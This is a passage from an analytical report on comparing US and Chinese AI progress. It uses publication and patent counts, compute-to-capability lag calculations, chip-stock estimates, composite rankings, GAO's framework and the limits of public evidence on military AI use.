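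These shares are imprecise because the database had no country for 39 percent of the papers, more than China's and America's shares combined. The American share fell by three percentage points in the year the unknown share jumped, so some of the fall may be due to missing addresses.

Papers, like patents, can get many of their citations from within their own country. A country with many researchers has many people who may cite their colleagues' work out of familiarity or as a favor. An analyst can check for this by counting only foreign citations, though that will undervalue good work on local problems.

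A larger weakness is that most papers come from universities, which build few of the leading models. Academic institutions produced 68 percent of AI papers in 2024, while companies built 92 percent of the notable models of 2025. Even a highly cited university paper may describe a method that the leading companies abandoned a year earlier.

### Companies that publish less

The number of company papers among the 100 most cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Companies also disclose less about their models. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report the size or training data of several of their largest models.

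The fall from 19 to 6 probably overstates the change. Google alone had seven papers in the 2024 list, more than the total for all companies, so that total must exclude papers written with university researchers. Some of the missing papers may have become joint papers. But companies were publishing less even before the current AI race. NCSES found that scientific articles with authors from American businesses, in all fields, fell from more than 58,000 in 2008 to about 51,000 in 2023, while total output mostly grew.

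### When a topic or a team goes quiet

To notice a silence like the one Flyorov found in 1942, an analyst needs a record of how much each team normally publishes. Suppose a team publishes 12 papers a year at random times. The chance that it publishes nothing for three months is about 5 percent (e⁻³), and for six months about 0.25 percent (e⁻⁶). An analyst who watches 200 such teams should expect about ten to be silent in any given quarter by chance, but only about one a year to be silent for a whole calendar half-year. Real papers cluster around conference deadlines, so comparing each quarter with the same quarter in earlier years is safer.

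Patents fell in at least two areas of generative AI in 2024 with no sign that a secret project was the cause. WIPO counted 523 generative AI patent families on molecules, genes and proteins in 2023 and only 397 in 2024, although generative AI patents as a whole increased by about a third. The number rose to 766 in 2025, after a drop that an analyst worried about biological weapons might have taken as a sign of secrecy. Patents on speech and music also fell in 2024. WIPO suggests that developers had begun to build voice systems on general-purpose language models, so the patents may have moved to other categories.

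The pattern of a silence can help separate its causes.

| Pattern | Explanation to check first |
|---|---|
| A topic fades in every country | Researchers lost interest, or the topic has a new name |
| One company publishes less on everything | Commercial secrecy |
| A team stops publishing and its members change employers | Ordinary job moves |
| A team stops publishing but stays together | Product work or secret research |
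| A topic fades at many institutions in one country but grows elsewhere | Government restrictions |

When companies and universities stop publishing at the same time, the change deserves the most attention, because they rarely share a commercial reason to stop. A lack of papers from one American laboratory now means little, since secrecy is routine there. It is more informative when a Chinese company that usually publishes its methods stops doing so, but the company may only have started to protect its profits.

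A laboratory can also delay its papers instead of withholding them. If it holds each one back for a year, its published output drops for a year and then returns to normal. After that, a count of its papers will show nothing unusual, even though each paper describes work that is a year older than before.

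## When the indicators disagree

Estimates of how far China is behind seem to differ greatly depending on whether they use chip counts or model tests. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, put American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and gave the United States roughly seven times as much compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the compute ratio at nine to one.

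A sevenfold advantage sounds enormous and a lead of half a year sounds small, so an analyst might conclude that one of the measurements is wrong. Perhaps China is hiding its weakness, or perhaps it has far more chips than anyone has counted. Both suspicions depend on an argument from compute to capability:

1. More compute makes better models.
2. Outsiders know how much compute each country has.
3. Both countries use their compute equally well.
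4. Therefore, a country with much less compute will have much worse models.

### What seven times the compute buys

More compute does make better models, but the improvement is smaller than one might expect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to the amount of computation in a model's training:

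C = k × ln F + b.

Here C is the model's capability, F is the number of training operations, b is the quality of the developer's methods, and k measures how much extra compute helps. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168.

By this formula, seven times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 7 ≈ 0.33 units of capability. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart. Gaining another 0.33 units from compute alone would take another sevenfold increase, to 49 times the original compute.

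### The 13-month illustration

Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's present model once better methods had cut the requirement by a factor of seven:

time = ln 7 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.09 years, or about 13 months.

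This is only an illustration. It assumes that the follower's compute never grows, that it learns of every new method immediately, and that the sixfold rate is right. That rate is very uncertain because it depends on k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of four models each. The families give fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold yearly rates, which correspond to about 17, 15 and 8 months.

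Most broad tests put China only four to eight months behind. Much of the difference disappears if the follower's compute grows too. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, of which better methods contributed about 0.30. The other 0.25 units imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. If the follower's compute grows at the same pace and stays at a seventh of the leader's, the lag is the capability gap divided by the leader's total rate of progress:

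lag = 0.33 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.6 years, or about 7 months.

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Lag if only methods improve | Lag if both countries' compute also grows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 7 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 9 | 15 months | 8 months |
| 12 | 17 months | 9 months |

A sevenfold gap in compute is therefore consistent with a lag of about seven months, so the two indicators may not disagree. With the lowest and highest of the three estimates of k, the lag would be about 5 or 8.5 months.

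The lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, to 0.69 units a year. At that pace, the same sevenfold gap gives a lag of under six months, although the follower's models are no closer in capability to the leader's.

### How much errors in the chip count matter

Outsiders have only rough estimates of China's compute. But capability depends on the logarithm of compute, so large errors in those estimates change the expected lag only modestly. The lag formula with growing compute gives the size of the change.

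Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and domestic production gives a stock inside China of 1.7 to 3.0 million. The expected lag differs by only about two months between the low and high ends of this range. Including ChinaTalk's estimate of remote compute shortens the lag by a little over a month and a half.

If remote compute were at King's ceiling of 9 million H100e, Chinese companies would have about six times as much compute available, and their expected lag would be more than six months shorter. King considers a figure near 670,000 far more likely, and the measured lag supports her view, since 9 million would imply almost no lag.

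An analyst can't use the lag to estimate the number of chips very precisely, though. A four-month lag fits a threefold gap in compute, and a nine-month lag fits a nearly twelvefold gap. Test results could reveal a large error in the chip count, but not an error of 30 or 40 percent.

### Do both sides use compute equally well?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China can make up for slower chips by using more of them, asking why Chinese companies couldn't "just put 4x, 10x" as many together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him and objects that a single national total is an incomplete measure. For example, counting Huawei's 910Cs at their estimated training value instead of their peak speed would cut the stock of compute inside China by about 17 percent but lengthen the expected lag by less than a month.

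Differences in method could matter more. A developer that needs half as much compute for the same result gains about two and a half months. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts don't consider this the only explanation for the narrow gap. Her article credits Chinese laboratories with greater efficiency. Scarcity gives them good reason to economize, but American companies also want to cut costs, and neither side publishes enough to show whose methods are better.

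### Other explanations for the short lag

The seven-month calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories adopt every improvement as soon as American ones do. They can't do this for methods that American companies keep secret, so the lag should be longer than seven months unless something else shortens it.

Shared ideas and distillation reduce the delay. Published papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs spread methods, and a laboratory that knows an approach works can avoid many failed experiments. Tarun Chhabra estimates that the lag without distillation would be 12 to 18 months. The 13-month illustration falls within that range, but the match isn't confirmation, because the illustration leaves out the growth of China's compute.

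The limited evidence suggests that China's chips are less concentrated in a few laboratories than America's. If they were more concentrated, Chinese laboratories might also be closer to American ones than the national totals suggest. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If so, every Chinese laboratory has much less than OpenAI. DeepSeek's reported allocation of Huawei chips is under 1 percent of the stock inside China, though it may use other chips as well.

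Finally, the measured lag may be too short because it compares released models. Outsiders can estimate the size of this error from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on December 4, 2026, with the company's results for both released and internal models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

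| Claude model | Released? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5, September | Yes | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2, the best released model | Yes | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | No | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | No | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | No | 186.3 |

The best internal model leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points. Anthropic's released models gained about 2.5 points a month between June and September, and its internal models gained about 3.5 a month between August and November. At those rates, the internal lead equals two to three months of progress. A Chinese model seven months behind the best public models could therefore be nine or ten months behind the best American models, including unreleased ones, unless Chinese labs have equally advanced unreleased models.

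### How little compute a leading model can need

Kaplan said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

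In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one of those outsiders, Vladimir Nesov, cut his estimate of the hardware used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

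The disclosure makes a country's compute stock a weaker indicator of how good its best model is. About 37,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months if they ran at 35 percent of peak 16-bit speed, the rate that DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply. That is about 2 percent of the compute stock inside China. A shortage of chips for a single training run is therefore unlikely to be what keeps Chinese laboratories from matching most Claude models.

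Anthropic had a reason to publicize the figure. Since June it had advocated applying AI regulation to models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, instead of 10²⁶, and McCandlish used the disclosure to argue that the higher threshold misses capable models. But he also acknowledged that publishing it would hurt Anthropic competitively, and the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models. The claim is more believable because both of these work against the company's interests. The figure may not apply to other companies, since Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

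### What compute still limits

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. A laboratory with seven times the chips can test about seven times as many ideas at once, even if its final training run is no larger than its rival's.

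Some methods also work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which dividing a model into experts saves only 10 percent of the compute in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. If many methods behave this way, a country limited to small runs would gain less from the same published idea. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this and assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, so their formula may understate the disadvantage of having fewer chips.

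The number of copies of a model a country can run grows in proportion to its chips, not logarithmically. Parrack argues that an advantage in chips will matter more as AI improves, because the copies can do AI research, work throughout the economy and, if needed, serve the military. On this view, a seven-month lead in models understates America's advantage, and the lead could grow if models take over more of the research.

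Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, a project using every chip in China would match an American company with a ninth of America's total. Understanding AI's estimate also implies that this project would have about as much compute as OpenAI. But pooling would take chips away from China's other developers and users, and chips from different makers are hard to combine in one training run.

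Compute therefore predicts some kinds of capability much better than others. A seventh of the compute means about a seventh as many copies and experiments, but may mean only a few months' lag in the best model. An analyst should check how large a lag the chips imply before treating a mismatch between chips and test scores as evidence of deception. If China's lag fell to one month while its chip count stayed the same, the formula would imply that it had about three-quarters of America's compute. That gap would be a good reason to look for hidden chips, unusually effective distillation or a new method.

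### Composite rankings

Some organizations combine indicators into a single score for each country. Because chips, papers and percentages have different units, the analyst first has to normalize them, which means converting them to a common scale. A common way is to give the lowest country 0, the highest 100, and the rest a score in proportion:

normalized score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value).

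The analyst then multiplies each score by a weight that represents the indicator's importance and adds the results. Here are three imaginary countries.

| Country | Compute (million H100e) | AI papers a year | People who use AI | Normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 21,000 | 30% | 100, 40, 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 45,000 | 36% | 15, 100, 20 |
| C | 0.5 | 5,000 | 60% | 0, 0, 100 |

The weights can put any of the three countries first.

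| Weights (compute, papers, use) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 60 | 37.5 | 25 | A, B, C |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 45 | 58.8 | 25 | B, A, C |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 28 | 35 | 60 | C, B, A |

Changing the weights from the first row to the last reverses the whole order, although nothing has changed in any of the countries.

The method of normalization can also change the ranking. With equal weights, A leads B by 46.7 to 45. If the analyst normalizes the logarithm of compute instead, as Ho and colleagues' formula would suggest for comparing models, B's compute score rises from 15 to about 46 and B leads with 55. Leaving C out of the ranking also puts B ahead of A. With only two countries, the higher one on each indicator scores 100 and the lower one 0, however close they are, so B gets 100 for both papers and use.

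Including several indicators of the same thing has the same effect as giving it more weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, splitting a benchmark into two similar ones makes it count about twice as much. A national ranking with separate entries for papers, citations and patents likewise counts research output three times, and a government that pays researchers to publish could raise all three.

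A combined score can help track one country over time if the weights stay fixed. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulations with realistic noise, it usually detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations without an acceleration. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, which would raise the estimated probability of an acceleration from 10 percent to 23 percent.

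### GAO's framework

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a method for comparing countries in May 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doesn't rank countries itself or fix a set of weights. It tells analysts to start with the outcome that policymakers care about and choose indicators to suit it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a target, such as higher productivity, better health care or stronger national security.
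2. Choose indicators that bear on the target.
3. Analyze the data.
4. Develop policy options.

GAO sorts the possible indicators into four "pillars": science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. It also separates "drivers", which help to cause an outcome, from "signals", which show progress toward it. Research spending is a driver of AI development, and papers and patents are signals. Drivers and signals roughly correspond to inputs and outputs, and GAO uses "signals" in a different sense from Jervis.

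In GAO's worked example, policymakers want to know how their country compares with others in helping companies export AI. The analysts turn this into a ranking of countries by their ability to influence global AI standards. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks would need different indicators, such as how well a rival's models score on hacking tests and how many copies of them the rival can run.

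Choosing the target first makes the weights easier to defend, because the analyst can explain why compute matters more for one purpose than for another. Setting the weights still requires judgment. When GAO surveyed experts on what matters most for developing AI, they overwhelmingly chose research, followed by data. For putting AI to use, they split their votes more evenly among five factors.

The framework is less suited to finding a rival's secret project. GAO designed it to assess American competitiveness through broad trends, not to measure changes in particular organizations' software or hardware.

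### Agreement between sources

Analysts who triangulate keep the pieces of evidence separate and check whether they agree. They might estimate how many chips a country has from company accounts, again from data center power, and again from the work the chips do. If one estimate is far from the others, they look for the mistake or deception behind the difference, which a composite ranking would hide by averaging the estimates.

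Agreement is valuable only to the extent that the sources make independent errors. If two estimates each have a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two has a typical error of

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2).

Averaging two estimates that are each typically off by 30 percent cuts the error to 21 percent if their errors are independent, but only to 28 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If both estimates come from the same source, averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

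Analysts of China's AI often draw on the same few sources.

| Findings that agree | What they share |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggling | Press investigations and CNAS's work |
| King's and ChinaTalk's estimates of remote compute | Press reports on the same kinds of projects |
| The calculated lag of seven months and Epoch AI's measured average of seven | Epoch AI's benchmark data |

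The seven-to-one ratio could also come from a single source. Wang's figure matches Epoch AI's October estimates, which put the two countries' shares of compute at 72 percent and 10 percent. If he took it from there, his essay adds no new evidence. A number can appear in a think tank report, a newspaper and a congressional hearing and still come from one spreadsheet, so an analyst should trace each figure to its origin before counting it as confirmation.

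Having people make estimates separately helps, but it can't replace missing data. Zakaria and Corvino worked separately on ChinaTalk's two estimates, yet the agreement between the estimates still depends on Corvino's guess about idle chips.

The best checks use evidence that different people collected for different purposes. For example, the lags of six and eight months that CAISI found support the seven-month calculation better than Epoch AI's measured lag does, because CAISI ran its own tests.

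Disagreement between good sources can also be informative. One example is a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over how to measure their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set limits on their models based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a better model. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. The two measures rank the models differently because pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

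Kaplan also objected that pretraining loss is easy to manipulate. According to 机器之心, he argued that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To look weaker on a broad capability index, it would have to sell worse products or lie about its results. Anthropic proposed tracking several measures side by side, with independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, but a rival government would not have that access.

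### Armed forces and intelligence services

All these methods need public evidence, and there is very little on how armed forces and intelligence services use AI. Corvino writes that military use "leaves essentially no public trace".

Military use could be important but too small to show up in a national chip count. If a running copy of a model needs eight chips, 10,000 H100s could run 1,250 copies around the clock, enough to search a lot of software for flaws or sort through many intercepted messages. Those chips would be about half a percent of the stock inside China, far less than the error in any estimate of that stock. They would need only about 15 megawatts, which an ordinary data center that also serves civilian customers could supply.

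Tests can show that a published model is able to write an attack on a browser, but not whether an intelligence service uses the model, has trained it further on secret data or trusts it enough to act on its results. An army can run an open-weight model on its own servers without sending requests to the developer, so even the developer may not know the army is using it.

Armed forces publicize some of their AI, but they choose what to show. GAO mentions a US Air Force demonstration in which an AI system piloted a U-2 spy plane and identified enemy launchers during a simulated strike. A foreign analyst could learn from this that the Air Force had such a system, but not how many aircraft could use it or how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it. The absence of a demonstration is even less informative, since a military would have reason to stay quiet if it had an excellent system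 or if it had none.

Hacking may leave evidence on the victims' computers. Investigators can sometimes work out who broke in, but it is harder to tell whether an AI model or a person found the flaw the hackers used. Successful spying may also go unnoticed for years. Public analysts mostly infer military use of AI from procurement notices, official doctrine and the occasional leak, which show what an organization wants or has bought more clearly than what it can do.
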